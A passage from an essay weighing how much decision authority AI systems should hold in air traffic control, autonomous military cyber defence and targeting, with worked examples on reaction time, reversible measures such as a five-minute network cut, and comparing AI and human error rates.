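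**Separating aircraft.** Performance is easier to measure here, because radar shows within seconds whether two aircraft are moving apart, and a busy centre handles thousands of flights a day. The two jets in the earlier example are 40 miles apart and closing at 16 miles a minute. If an AI's instruction has no effect and the controller notices after one minute, 24 miles remain, which leaves 71 seconds before the jets are within five miles of each other. If the controller notices after two minutes, only 11 seconds are left, so an error that is easy to correct at first soon becomes impossible to correct.

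Air traffic control is the best of the three cases for letting AI earn authority gradually, starting where traffic is light. AI has not earned that authority yet, since Project Bluebird's agents failed on safety. The need for speed is a weaker argument for AI here, because controllers normally have minutes to act and TCAS already covers the last seconds before a possible collision. One controller was working two screens on the night of the Überlingen collision, but having a second controller at work would have been a simpler remedy than AI.

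Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory made the best-known case for autonomous network defence in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (2018). He imagines that an enemy has infected a vehicle's computer while the vehicle's radio is jammed or silent. Headquarters can't help, and soldiers nearby lack the time or skill, so an agent on the vehicle would hunt the malware itself, and human control would often be impossible. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (2018), from a NATO research group that Kott chaired, makes a similar case, arguing that experts are scarce, people react too slowly and connections are poor.

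Kott admits that the agent might break the computer or delete important data. Commanders would have to weigh that risk against the death or destruction an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. The agent would follow rules of engagement and could take destructive action only on the computer where it was installed. Kott's argument doesn't cover disconnecting a whole unit, which is a much larger step.

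Speed still matters, because if malware doubles the number of infected computers every two minutes, one becomes 32 in ten minutes and about 1,000 in 20. But if the software disconnects a military unit because of a false alarm, 200 soldiers could lose their orders and air-raid warnings for an hour. Staff can restore the connection later, but by then the soldiers may have missed a warning they needed. The unit may also be unable to report the mistake, because it would use the same connection to do so. An enemy who learned what triggers the disconnection could set it off just before an attack.

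A temporary cut would solve much of this problem. The software could isolate infected machines at once and block the unit's data link for five minutes, leaving voice radio open. An officer would have that time to call the unit and decide whether to extend the block. Otherwise, the link would reopen. The unit would bear the risk of a false alarm for those five minutes, and commanders should accept that risk before a battle, knowing which units cannot operate without the link.

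### Where the disagreement lies

Designers can make a decision easier to reverse, as with the temporary cut, or allow more time for it by holding more reserve or spacing aircraft further apart. Some disputes that appear to be about principle are really about whether anyone will accept the added expense or reduced capacity. Wider spacing, for example, gives a controller longer to think but lets fewer aircraft land each hour.

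Basing an AI's authority on its performance requires detecting its errors. If an army strikes a building and never learns who was inside, its targeting software can have a perfect record because nobody recorded the mistakes. The army then cannot tell when performance has fallen and authority should be withdrawn. It also has no sound basis for expanding the software's authority until investigators check a fair sample of strikes on the ground. The same lack of information makes it hard to show that officers choose targets well.

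An AI should be compared with the people who would actually be on duty. Suppose a tired crew makes 50 serious errors in 10,000 decisions and an AI makes ten. Anyone who would still reserve those decisions for people must accept 40 more errors to preserve responsibility or self-government. Amodei accepts that kind of trade for governing a country, and Sparrow would accept it for killing in war. The trade is much harder to defend when the task is keeping two airliners apart.

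Comparing total errors can also be misleading. A crew's 50 errors are probably spread over months, and colleagues may catch many of them, whereas an AI's ten errors could all happen on one night, in every control room that runs the same model.
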